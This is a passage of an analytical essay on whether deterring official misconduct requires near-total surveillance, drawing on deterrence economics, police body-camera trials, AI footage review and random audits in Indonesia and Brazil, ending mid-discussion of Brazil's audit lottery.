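# The surveillance-versus-power dilemma: deterring official misconduct without building a tool of total control

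## The argument, and how much monitoring deterrence needs

Official misconduct is rule-breaking by someone who holds public power. It ranges from petty bribery and unlawful force to an attempt to seize the state. Deterring it seems to require close monitoring, but monitoring close enough to catch nearly all of it might give the watchers near-total control. The surveillance-versus-power dilemma is the apparent choice between leaving misconduct undeterred and risking that control.

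A customs officer is working the night shift at a container port when an importer offers her $20,000 to pass one container without opening it. Nobody else is in the inspection shed, both of them want to keep the deal secret, and the people the smuggled goods will harm don't know there is anything to complain about. If she accepts, the only trace may be a form she signed, identical to the forms for honest inspections. A camera in the shed would help a little, but she can arrange the bribe by phone and collect it in a car park. So it seems that someone has to watch the shed, the phone, the bank account and the car park, and anyone who can see all of that can use it for much more than stopping bribes.

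Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Officials can hide misconduct.
2. Deterring misconduct requires detecting it.
3. Detecting it reliably requires near-total monitoring, which covers almost all of a person's conduct, so that almost no violation escapes notice.
4. Whoever runs near-total monitoring gains control over everyone it covers.

If all of this holds, a society must either live with hidden misconduct or build an instrument of total control.

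Few people dispute the empirical claim that officials can hide misconduct. In a talk about the risks that surveillance will be too weak to prevent catastrophe or will slide into authoritarianism, Garfinkel (2018) mentioned that analysts at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, looked up their partners and exes often enough to have a jargon word for it, "LoveInt". In *Privacy and Power*, the security writer Bruce Schneier describes a murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The recording contradicted the New York detective who had questioned him. Without it, a court would have had only the detective's word against the suspect's.

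If people weigh consequences, it more or less follows that deterrence requires detection, though whether officials do weigh them is a question of fact. The claims about near-total monitoring and about control are entirely empirical. Neither is obvious, and the dilemma holds only if both are true.

### When a bribe stops paying

Economists have a simple way to ask how much detection is enough. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats an offence as a gamble. A person commits it if the utility expected from it exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility as

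p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment and p the probability of conviction. For someone indifferent to risk this shrinks to Y − p × f. Call the gain g and the sanction S, and misconduct does not pay when

p × S ≥ g.

The sanction S is everything the officer loses when punished, which may include their job, pension, money or liberty. The detection probability p is the chance that a given violation is noticed, reported and punished, so recording it on camera does not by itself count as detection.

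Suppose, for illustration, that the customs officer stands to lose $200,000. Taking the $20,000 bribe then gains her nothing on average once p reaches 10%, even if the other nine bribes in ten go unpunished. Deterring her therefore takes far less than near-total monitoring.

Few officials have $200,000 at stake unless the job itself is worth that much, and here Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, offered a remedy: pay enforcers so well that dismissal hurts. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, gives the core of their model in a few lines. An officer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. If she takes a bribe b and someone detects it, she falls back to v. If nobody does, she has b + w. She is indifferent between honesty and the bribe when

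w = p × v + (1 − p) × (b + w), or, rearranged, w − v = b × (1 − p) / p.

With a bribe of $20,000 and a detection probability p of 10%, the wage premium has to be worth $180,000. Adding the $20,000 that the officer forfeits if she is detected gives the $200,000 in the example, so the two conditions are equivalent. An officer with twelve years until retirement would need about $15,000 a year above her market wage, ignoring interest. At a detection probability of 1%, the premium would have to be worth $1.98 million, which no treasury would pay to every customs officer.

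Because a premium like this makes the post valuable, Becker and Stigler suggested that the state sell it for an entry fee that brings the officer's net earnings back to the market level. In theory, the state could then let the rate of detection fall towards zero and save the cost of audits. But Olken points out that a government that collects a large fee from every recruit has a reason to dismiss honest officers and sell their posts again, so the state could abuse its power even without surveillance.

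Some evidence suggests that pay and monitoring work together. Olken reproduces a test by the economists Di Tella and Schargrodsky, who studied what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies before and after a crackdown on corruption in 1996. Prices fell by 14.6% during the nine months of most intense monitoring, then rose by about five percentage points as monitoring slackened. Better-paid procurement officers got lower prices than others only in this later period. That fits the formula reasonably well, since a wage premium has no effect if nobody checks and is unnecessary if auditors check everything. The study covers only one city and 544 purchases, so the evidence is limited.

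### Why a huge penalty cannot replace detection

Under the condition p × S ≥ g, doubling the sanction deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. Becker noted that catching people costs money, while raising some penalties, such as fines, costs almost nothing, so the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is a very low p and a very high S. If that worked on officials, it would resolve the dilemma, because the state could audit only one officer in a hundred thousand and impose a ruinous penalty for any misconduct it found.

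In practice, almost nobody follows Becker's recipe. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* starts from the observation that employers spend money on monitoring their staff, even though they might seem well placed to follow it. The recipe has several problems. Becker himself noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very severe, in which case raising S lowers p. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds the problem of marginal deterrence: if the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking five dollars, he loses nothing more by taking five thousand. Similarly, an officer who would forfeit her pension over one small bribe has little reason to refuse a large one once she has taken the first.

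The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Some of his evidence comes from attempts to lengthen sentences that were already long. Heavier federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on gun homicide. California's "three strikes" law lowered arrests by about 20% among people with two strikes against them, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, in a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent and nearly certain prospect of a short stay in jail got people to pay. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

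This research deals mostly with street crime and unpaid fines, and officials are in a different position. But Nagin's explanation of why the certainty of being caught deters so strongly may apply to them fairly well. Much of the harm an arrest does to a person is informal, such as censure from friends and family and a loss of social and economic standing, and this harm depends more on exposure than on the sentence. A salaried official with a reputation probably has more standing to lose than the average burglar. So deterrence needs a real chance of detection, and once that chance exists, a moderate sanction can be enough.

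### From a recording to a punishment

How much monitoring does it take to reach 10%? Nagin observes that the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the justice system. The same breakdown works for an official whom someone is monitoring. A device or a form has to record the violation, someone has to review the record, the reviewer has to report what it contains, and an authority has to punish the officer:

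p = recorded × reviewed × reported × punished,

where each factor is the chance of that step given that the steps before it have happened. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The last column gives the sanction that would be needed to deter a bribe of $20,000.

| Case | Recorded | Reviewed | Reported | Punished | p | Sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45% | $4.4 million |
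| Record everything | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | $4.0 million |
| Report and punish without fail | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8% | $1.1 million |
| Review 45% of records | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.1% | $198,000 |
| Review everything | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% | $89,000 |

At the starting point, the cameras capture nine violations in ten, yet an officer who takes a bribe runs a risk of less than half a percent. Recording the remaining tenth would add almost nothing to deterrence. Reviewing all of the existing records would multiply the risk by fifty with no extra recording, and reviewing somewhat under half of them is enough to deter the officer with $200,000 to lose. The premise that detection needs near-total monitoring conflates how much of people's lives the state records with how likely a violation is to have consequences. These can differ so much that a government could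 record nearly everything and deter almost nobody.

Reviewing everything means accusing more people by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly flags one honest inspection in a hundred, ten thousand honest inspections produce a hundred false accusations. Stigler counts such errors as a cost of enforcement and notes that convicting the innocent also weakens deterrence. If an honest officer faces a chance e of punishment anyway, taking the bribe adds only p − e to her risk, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − e) × S ≥ g.

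The other caution is that AI review can add power even when it adds no recording. Footage that nobody has time to watch threatens people far less than the same footage reviewed in full. The shortage of reviewers has weakened deterrence, but it has also protected the people on the tapes, and AI removes that shortage. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), an essay on power and AI, contrasts surveillance by human beings, which takes a great deal of labour and money, with automated surveillance, which takes little of either. Automation therefore makes it much cheaper to deter the customs officer, and also to watch everybody else.

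### Who monitors the monitors

The reporting factor of 0.5 means that a reviewer who sees a violation keeps quiet half the time. He may be lazy, a friend of the officer, or taking money himself. An officer who faces a loss of $200,000 would rationally pay him up to that amount. If they settle on $100,000 and the reviewer also has $200,000 to lose, deterring him takes a detection probability of 50%, five times what the original bribe required. Raising the sanction on the officer alone makes matters worse, because the officer would then pay more for the reviewer's silence.

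The regress of monitors is the problem that whoever watches officials is also an official who needs watching. A second reviewer could check the first, and a third could check the second, but nobody would check the person at the top.

It is also hard to tell from outside whether a monitor is doing the job. A month without a bribery case could mean that deterrence worked perfectly or that the reviewer wasn't checking. Stigler insists that an enforcement agency needs incentives as well as a mandate, and the obvious incentive is to pay by the case. But *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an economic analysis of delegated monitoring, strengthens an older argument that enforcers paid this way will not monitor intensively, because they can foresee that strong deterrence would leave them few cases to be paid for.

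The regress can also trap a whole service in corruption. In one of Olken's models, the chance of detection is the share of colleagues who are honest, so p = 1 − c when a fraction c is corrupt. An official then steals if w − v is less than b × c / (1 − c). If the bribe b and the job premium w − v are both $20,000, the tipping point is one half. When fewer than half of officials are corrupt, honesty pays and the service drifts towards it, but when more than half are, corruption spreads. Olken infers that a temporary crackdown can have permanent effects. If so, the heavy monitoring that cleans up a corrupt service need not be permanent, though the model assumes that honest colleagues will report what they see.

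The economists Leonid Hurwicz and David Rahman showed formally how the regress of monitors watching monitors might end. David Brin, the author of *The Transparent Society*, gives a political answer in *On Surveillance and Privacy*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He wants the public to watch those who watch it, and he argues that democracy, markets, science and courts already depend on this kind of reciprocal accountability. This seems a good answer for a traffic stop, where any passer-by has a phone, but it is less help in a customs shed at night or inside an intelligence agency, where few outsiders can see what happens.

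### How monitoring becomes control

Someone who can see almost everything a person does can threaten to expose it, and can choose whom to punish, since nearly everyone breaks some rule. They can also detect opposition while it is still barely organised. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe how a government with decent motives might create this kind of power. To prevent terrorism with AI, it adopts intense surveillance and restricts the strongest systems to a trusted minority, but it overcorrects and becomes a totalitarian regime that nobody can dislodge. They argue that earlier totalitarian regimes needed millions of willing functionaries, whereas AI would let an ever smaller group do the same work. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise finds that AI adds to older methods by sharply reducing the cost and labour of mass surveillance,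 and notes that such practices are not confined to authoritarian states.

Who the monitoring covers matters a great deal. Schneier favours cameras on police, in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and wherever else officials wield power over the public, and he contrasts these with programmes that monitor everyone. The customs officer's conduct in the inspection shed is public business in a way that her evenings are not. On this view, the dilemma is framed wrongly when it moves from monitoring officials at work to monitoring people in general.

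The distinction is sound, but it does not completely remove the danger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how societies might lose control through step-by-step adoption of AI, points out that police, intelligence services and armies restrain a government partly because their members can refuse orders. A ruler who monitors every officer closely can punish refusal as easily as bribery. So a scheme that monitors only officials could still strengthen the ruler by making the whole state obedient.

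Legal scholars have tried to address the worry about power in the rules for new technology. Ferguson (2022), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, finds fault with earlier approaches to police surveillance, including trusting the police, banning the tools and regulating them with audits and policies. He proposes a "tyrant test" that judges a technology by the power it confers. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, warns that AI in law enforcement may be pushing democracies towards authoritarianism, but thinks courts and lawmakers could stop this shift.

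The fourth premise is weakest on that last point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration of power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must also explain why the available means of correction fail. A monitoring office may hold a great deal of information, but others can still check it if it answers to a court, publishes its rules and can lose its budget. Near-total monitoring makes control possible, but whether control follows depends on whether the bodies that check the monitor can still act, and on whether the monitor can watch them too.

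### Deterrence for what purpose?

How much monitoring is enough depends on what it has to achieve, and three aims tend to get mixed up here.

Reducing common misconduct is the least demanding aim, because the expected sanction, p × S, only has to exceed the gain, g, for most officials most of the time. Repeat offenders are also more likely to be caught. Stigler notes that if the chance of conviction is p for one offence, the chance of at least one conviction in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each bribe carries an independent 10% risk of detection, a customs officer who takes one every week has a 99.6% chance of being punished at least once within a year. Partial checks, a decent salary and a sanction that is actually applied should be nearly enough. The premise that deterrence needs near-total monitoring looks plainly false for this aim.

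Preventing every instance of misconduct is harder, because the condition would have to hold even for the official with the least to lose and the biggest offer, and for the reckless one who never weighs the gain against the risk. Becker remarks that if deterrence were the only aim, p could be raised close to 1, and that cost prevents this. But if a smuggler offers the customs officer $400,000 and she has $200,000 to lose, no detection probability will deter her, because p cannot exceed 1. Demanding zero misconduct therefore pushes a government towards near-total monitoring without achieving zero. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a more modest standard for the risks that concern them, which is monitoring at the minimum level that makes those risks negligible, with no possibility of using it to suppress dissent.

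The formula fails for a different reason when the crime is a seizure of power. A bribed officer can lose her pension years later, but a plotter who succeeds controls the courts that would have punished him, so he can be punished only if someone stops the attempt in time. If q is the chance of that, S is what he stands to lose and g is what supreme power is worth to him, the plot is not worthwhile when q × S ≥ (1 − q) × g. If g is ten times S, q has to reach about 91%. Monitors can't count on repeated offences to catch him either, because he needs to try only once. Stigler noticed that repeated offending gives criminals a strong reason to make a few attempts at very large sums, and seizing the state is the extreme case.

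Deterring a coup requires reliable monitoring, but not near-total monitoring. A coup depends on a small number of commands, units and systems, so the monitoring can usually leave out places like customs sheds. Until now, a coup has also needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot, so much of the detection happened without deliberate monitoring. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that automating the security forces would weaken this check. The fewer people a plot needs, the more detection depends on deliberately monitoring those at the top, who are often in charge of the monitors.

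## Body-worn cameras on police

Police officers use the state's power on the public every day, usually with no superior present. Since the 2010s, many forces have tried to monitor patrols with small video and audio recorders that officers wear on their clothing or glasses. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) describes these as probably the fastest-spreading technology in modern police history. By 2016, 60% of local police departments in the United States had fully deployed their cameras. Researchers have run dozens of trials, so the cameras are a good test of whether recording officials deters misconduct.

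### How a camera scheme works

A department first has to decide when the camera records. Officers have to press a button to start recording on many models, which also save a short stretch of video from before the press. In Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, officers had to record every encounter except those with informants and those involving sexual assaults on minors, according to Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*. The Military Police of São Paulo, who patrol Brazil's largest city, kept cameras running for the whole shift. Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence*, note that few forces in the world do this.

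The footage must then be stored, and someone must be allowed to watch it. The Rialto system uploaded each officer's videos at the end of the shift to a web-based archive that kept an inventory of them, so the officer did not keep the only copy. São Paulo requires supervisors to review their subordinates' footage regularly and encourages them to give feedback. Elsewhere, a recording may go unwatched unless somebody complains.

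The last decision is who may release the footage, and the law on this varies widely. A 2016 North Carolina statute removed police recordings from the public record and required a court order to release them. In most places the police department holds the archive, so an officer accused of violence works for the organisation that controls the evidence.

### What the trials found

The Rialto experiment was the first randomised trial of body cameras. For a year from February 2012, Ariel and colleagues randomly assigned 988 shifts to have cameras or not, with the same 54 officers working both kinds. Officers used force in 8 incidents with cameras and 17 without, or 0.33 and 0.78 per 1,000 contacts with the public. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of force without cameras to force with them runs from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, or no difference.

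Complaints against Rialto's officers fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. Two of those three came from shifts with cameras, which weakens the case that the cameras caused the drop. Ariel and colleagues suspect that officers' better behaviour carried over into shifts without cameras. Oregon Knowledge Bank's *Accountability and BWC* reports that a later trial at several sites found a similar pattern in complaints. The explanation may be right, but a before-and-after comparison in one small department can't separate the effect of the cameras from anything else that changed that year.

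A much larger trial in Washington, DC, found no statistically significant effect of cameras on use of force, complaints, arrests or court outcomes. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly gave cameras to 1,189 officers and withheld them from 1,035, then followed both groups for at least seven months. They estimated that cameras caused 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effects were small and insignificant in all seven police districts.

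A systematic review by Lum and colleagues pooled 30 studies and estimated an average fall of 6.8% in police use of force, with a confidence interval from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Complaints fell by 16.6%, though it isn't clear whether officers behaved better or people complained less readily. Results varied widely. A trial with more than 400 officers in Las Vegas found significantly fewer complaints and reports of force among officers with cameras, while CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, part of a US Justice Department catalogue of programme ratings, lists an Australian scheme as having negative effects on both.

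Studies from Brazil then reported much bigger effects. *Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a 14-week trial in the southern state of Santa Catarina, in which 150 officers wore cameras and 295 did not. The trial compared individual police calls instead of officers or shifts. Officers reported using force on 0.69% of calls without a camera and 0.26% of calls with one, a fall of 61.2%. Force was rare, so the estimate rests on few incidents. But underreporting probably makes the measured fall smaller than the true one, because officers who know they are being recorded have more reason to admit to using force.

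The São Paulo study measured killings, which are harder to leave out of the records. Police there introduced cameras in three waves between June 2021 and April 2022, and Fagundes and colleagues compared precincts that had them with precincts still waiting for them. Killings by police fell by 51.8%, from 0.386 to about 0.186 per precinct every two months. Killings of Black people fell by 71.8%, while the change for White people, whose rate was already much lower, was not statistically significant. Officers handled 12.6% more incidents and arrests stayed level, so they didn't seem to be avoiding work.

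The police sent cameras to the more violent units first rather than assigning them at random. The estimate becomes smaller and less certain when the data are split by month. The comparison had to end in August 2022, once every unit had cameras, so it provides little evidence on whether the effect lasts.

### Why the results differ

Part of the gap may come from how researchers ran the trials. If an officer without a camera patrols beside one with a camera, both are on film, and comparing the two officers understates the effect. Barbosa and colleagues showed this with their own data. When they compared officers instead of calls, the estimated reduction in use of force shrank from 61.2% to 26.5%. When they compared shifts, it shrank to about 16% and was no longer statistically significant. Lum and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the studies they reviewed probably had some such contamination.

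Contamination probably explains some of the difference between the Brazilian and Washington results, but not all of it. About a third of calls in Washington involved only officers without cameras, and another third involved officers with and without them. So another officer was recording on about half the calls that officers without cameras attended. If a camera cut force on a call by 60%, the group without cameras would use force at 70% of the old rate and the camera group at 40%. The camera group would still use about 43% less force than the other group. Yokum and colleagues say their sample was large enough to detect small effects, and they saw no change over time in either group after the cameras arrived.

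Activation rules may also matter, since a camera deters less when it is off. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where officers have little say over when to record, though they call for more research. Scientia's *Police Body Worn Cameras in Rio's Favelas* describes a trial in Rio de Janeiro, covering 857 officers and 52,000 shifts, in which officers had to film every interaction with civilians. Barbosa and colleagues note that the cameras produced little footage because officers rarely complied.

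Still, strict activation doesn't guarantee a result. Washington's officers had to start recording as soon as a call came in, and nearly always did, with no measurable effect. In Santa Catarina, officers recorded only 24% of the calls on which at least one of them had a camera, yet use of force fell steeply. Some calls were legitimately left unrecorded, because the rules required filming only when officers met members of the public. Even so, the largest proportional effect in these studies came from a scheme that left most calls unrecorded, which casts doubt on the premise that deterrence needs near-total monitoring.

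The level of violence before cameras are introduced seems to matter more, since cameras can only prevent misconduct that would otherwise have happened. Police in São Paulo state killed 867 people in 2019, compared with 1,116 killed by police in the whole United States. In the area Fagundes and colleagues studied, the precincts with the most killings saw a fall of 67.9%, while those with few saw no change. In Santa Catarina, the effect on hostile encounters was nearly five times larger, in absolute terms, in places where police had previously used more force. A study by Kim, which Fagundes and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern across US police agencies.

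It is less clear how much of the difference depends on whether departments review the footage. *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, a page from Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy that funds research on the question, suggests that the mixed results may be partly because departments can check only a fraction of their video. São Paulo's supervisors did check footage, and killings fell. But São Paulo also had always-on cameras and a very violent police force, and Fagundes and colleagues say that they cannot test the role of supervision directly.

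In Santa Catarina, the cameras worked when junior officers wore them but had no detectable effect when only senior officers did. Junior officers recorded more, and Barbosa and colleagues suggest that they may also have more to lose in their careers. The effect on force disappeared on days when the researchers withheld the cameras. That fits deterrence better than a lasting change in officers' character, and it counts somewhat against the theory that Rialto's officers kept up their good behaviour on unrecorded shifts.

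### Automated review

The Washington trial helps explain why so much footage goes unwatched. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, averaging just over 11 minutes, or roughly 145,000 hours in total for 1,189 officers. Watching a year's footage once would take more than seventy full-time staff and cost over $4 million at $30 an hour.

Truleo, an American company, sells software that reviews footage in place of human reviewers. It scores officers for professionalism and risk, and supervisors can send an officer a clip of a good interaction with a compliment. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reported that one agency paid $36,000 a year for it, that larger departments paid more, and that about 30 agencies were customers, including the New York Police Department. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, led randomised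 trials of the software at the police department in Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office in Richland County, South Carolina. They tested the effect of reviewing footage rather than wearing a camera, a question the camera trials had left open. In Aurora, which was under a consent decree, a legally binding agreement to reform, unprofessional conduct became less common. In Richland County, which had no such outside oversight, the change was an increase in highly professional conduct.

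The results are encouraging but fairly narrow. An officer can be polite while conducting an unlawful search or taking a bribe, and officers scored on their manner may mostly learn which phrases score well. Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology* describes a further trial in Arizona that counts Truleo's own scores among its outcomes. An improvement in those scores alone wouldn't show that an independent observer would see any improvement. The researchers also planned to track what officers did, such as how often they made proactive stops.

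*Artificial intelligence in police research* compared AI review of videos from a de-escalation trial with trained human observers' assessments of the same videos, and found some correlation between the two. The AI review may be accurate enough to compare groups of officers in a study, but it is a much weaker basis for disciplining an individual, because scores that are right on average can still be wrong about a particular officer.

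Who defines good conduct matters too. In Los Angeles, a project led by University of Southern California researchers has asked people with different backgrounds, including residents and former officers, to rate recorded traffic stops, and uses their ratings to train its software. This makes the standard easier to debate than a vendor's private formula. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent tests of the claimed benefits, democratic approval before a department deploys such a tool, and ongoing public input into its design.

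Police unions have objected for different reasons. Seattle's department stopped using Truleo in 2023 after the officers' union protested. The surveys that Lum and colleagues summarise suggest why officers might accept cameras but refuse the review. Officers tend to like cameras because footage protects them against false or one-sided complaints. An archive opened only after a complaint is enough for that, whereas software that reviews every shift exposes them to discipline for things nobody complained about.

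That objection is partly self-interested, but most people would make it if their own working day were constantly reviewed. A department could partly address it by limiting the software to specified kinds of serious misconduct and having a person check every flag before it affects anyone's career. Fagundes and colleagues estimate that São Paulo's camera scheme returned between 8 and 11 times its net cost in public benefits, mostly because it prevented so many deaths. A city with few police killings should expect a much lower return.

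### When the camera turns on the public

Body-worn cameras are meant to monitor police officers, but they point away from the officers who wear them. As a result, nearly all of the footage is about members of the public, many of them victims, witnesses or passers-by.

Deterring misconduct and protecting privacy call for different rules on when a camera records. Continuous recording leaves an officer no chance to hide what she does, which is why São Paulo chose it, but it also captures the inside of every home she enters and the face of every person at a protest she polices. Letting her turn the camera on and off protects those people better, but also lets her turn it off before she hits someone.

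Cameras can also increase the state's control over the public. In São Paulo, officers with cameras reported 99.5% more domestic violence, apparently because ignoring a case on film had become risky for them. That is a clear gain if the victims wanted help. But Barbosa and colleagues warn that when cameras reduce officers' discretion, officers may also report more minor offences, such as possession of small amounts of drugs. An officer who might once have let a teenager go with a warning now has to do so on camera. Officers who are recorded follow the rules more closely, so the public faces stricter enforcement of every rule, including bad ones.

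In the Arizona trial, Truleo's automated review software also scores community members for gratitude, risk and noncompliance. A supervisor could fairly use these scores to account for the difficulty of an encounter when judging an officer's conduct. But if a department stored the scores by name, a system it bought to monitor its own staff would also give it a record of which residents are uncooperative.

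Face recognition would make it easy to name the people in the footage. The software converts a face into a numerical template and compares it with templates from a watch list or photo database. On a body camera, it could identify people as an officer walks past, without the officer stopping or suspecting them. California banned face recognition on police body cameras for three years from 2020, then let the ban lapse. Axon, which supplied Rialto's cameras when it was called Taser, said in 2019 that it would not put face recognition on its cameras, after its ethics board advised against it. By December 2025 it was testing the technology with the police in Edmonton, Canada, using a watch list of about 7,000 people.

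Footage of a protest can show whether an officer struck a demonstrator, but police can also use it to compile a list of the demonstrators. A department could reduce this risk by deleting footage quickly unless someone files a complaint and by barring face searches of the archive. Both rules preserve most of the evidence about officers, which suggests that the trade-off is much less rigid than the dilemma implies. However, someone outside the department would need to check that it follows these rules, since officers already misuse other police databases.

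In January 2026, federal agents shot dead two people in Minneapolis, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during a large deportation operation. The next month Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, announced body cameras for the department's officers in the city. Meanwhile, the Democratic leaders in Congress, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, were demanding cameras as one of their conditions for funding the department. They also wanted rules on the storage of footage and access to it, and a ban on databases of people who take part in protests. Their demands addressed both misconduct and surveillance, since a camera on an immigration agent could restrain the agent but also help him find people to deport or protesters to investigate.

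### Filming the powerful

David Brin wants the public to watch the officials who watch them, and he would not rely on the state's cameras to do it. He thinks powerful institutions probably can't be kept from seeing ordinary people, and he expects officials to behave better once they know anyone nearby may be recording them.

Bystander video has a clear advantage over body-camera footage because the police do not control the archive. When Derek Chauvin, a Minneapolis police officer, killed George Floyd in May 2020, the department's first statement described a medical incident during a police interaction. A teenager's phone video, posted online within hours, showed Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck. The officers were also wearing cameras, but the public could not freely watch that footage until August. A jury convicted Chauvin of murder the following year. Similarly, after Pretti's death, officials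 said he had approached agents with a handgun, but bystanders' videos showed him holding a phone.

These cases show that public filming can expose official lies. They are weaker evidence that it deters officials, since the officers in both cases acted in front of people who were openly filming them. Yokum and colleagues considered whether phones and security cameras in Washington were already deterring officers, leaving body cameras nothing to add. They looked at police use of force at night, when fewer other cameras are likely to capture an encounter, and found no effect of body cameras then either. That doesn't rule out deterrence by bystanders, but it doesn't support the idea that their phones were masking a large effect of body cameras.

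A more basic objection is that recording misconduct does not give people the power to punish it. Police who film a citizen breaking the law can arrest him, while a citizen who films an officer doing so can publish the video and hope that a prosecutor acts on it. In 2014 a bystander filmed a New York officer with his arm around the neck of Eric Garner, who said repeatedly that he could not breathe and died soon afterwards. A grand jury declined to indict the officer, and the department took five years to dismiss him. The recording was about as clear as such evidence gets, so more cameras would not have changed much.

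The imbalance grows when officials can hide who they are. Police with face recognition can identify a stranger in a crowd, but a citizen who films a masked immigration agent may have no way to learn his name. After Pretti's death, even Minnesota's state investigators said that federal officers had kept them from the scene, although the investigators had a search warrant. Brin could fairly reply that this is a failure of reciprocity and that his proposal would require officials to be identifiable. But the proposal would then depend on laws on masks, badges and access to evidence, and on courts and prosecutors willing to enforce them against the government.

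## Random audits and secret integrity tests

Police departments with body cameras tend to record a great deal and review little of it. Auditors, by contrast, usually pick a few officials, review their records thoroughly, and leave everyone else unsure whether they will be next. If that uncertainty changes how people behave, a government can deter misconduct while looking at only a small part of what its officials do. Economists have tested this in field experiments, mostly on the theft of public money.

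### Road accounts in Java

In 2003, 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, were each about to surface a dirt road with a grant from a national programme, typically about $8,800. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, arranged for the government's audit agency to tell 283 of them, chosen at random by subdistrict, that it would certainly audit their project. The others kept their usual audit risk of about 4%. The auditors would check the project's books, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting.

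Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After construction, his own engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost during construction without theft.

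In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.058), and one way of analysing the data shrinks it to 4.8 points. The evidence is stronger when the estimate includes extras such as culverts and retaining walls. Olken puts the reduction at about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money. The threat of an audit seems to explain the reduction, since the effect was no larger where auditors had also visited during construction.

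Although the audits were certain to happen rather than limited to a sample of villages, each one was narrow. Auditors checked one project's accounts and one stretch of gravel road. Officials stole less even though the auditors did not monitor the village head's messages or movements. This counts against the premise that detection needs near-total monitoring, although nearly a fifth of the money still disappeared.

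Olken's experiment raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, but much of the theft continued because audits seldom led to punishment. The auditors found fault in 90% of the villages, but mostly with procedure. Half had not kept the expense ledger properly, and 38% had broken the rules on tendering. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare in any case, so an official had more to fear from embarrassment or a lost election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6%.

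Some officials also seem to have switched to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road (the average household's chance was 30%). Officials who expected an audit may have wanted workers they could trust, but relatives of village officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs, which looks more like nepotism.

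Olken's experiment in the same villages also tested David Brin's hope that the public can watch its officials. Olken had hundreds of invitations handed out to the meetings where project leaders account for their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending barely changed. Theft of wages fell substantially, because workers came to claim money the project owed them. Materials made up most of the budget, and theft of them did not fall. Everyone would benefit from a thicker layer of rock, so each villager could leave the complaining to somebody else.

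### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil offers a better test of sampling. In 2003 its federal comptroller's office, the CGU, began choosing municipalities for audit by public draw, using the same machinery as a popular money lottery. Teams of auditors spent a week or two in each, examining how it had used federal funds over the previous few years. The CGU published their reports and sent them to prosecutors.

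A municipality had only about a 5% chance of being audited each year, but auditors could inspect a corrupt contract for some time after the mayor's staff signed it. If auditors look back three years, the chance that they arrive in time to examine a given contract is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

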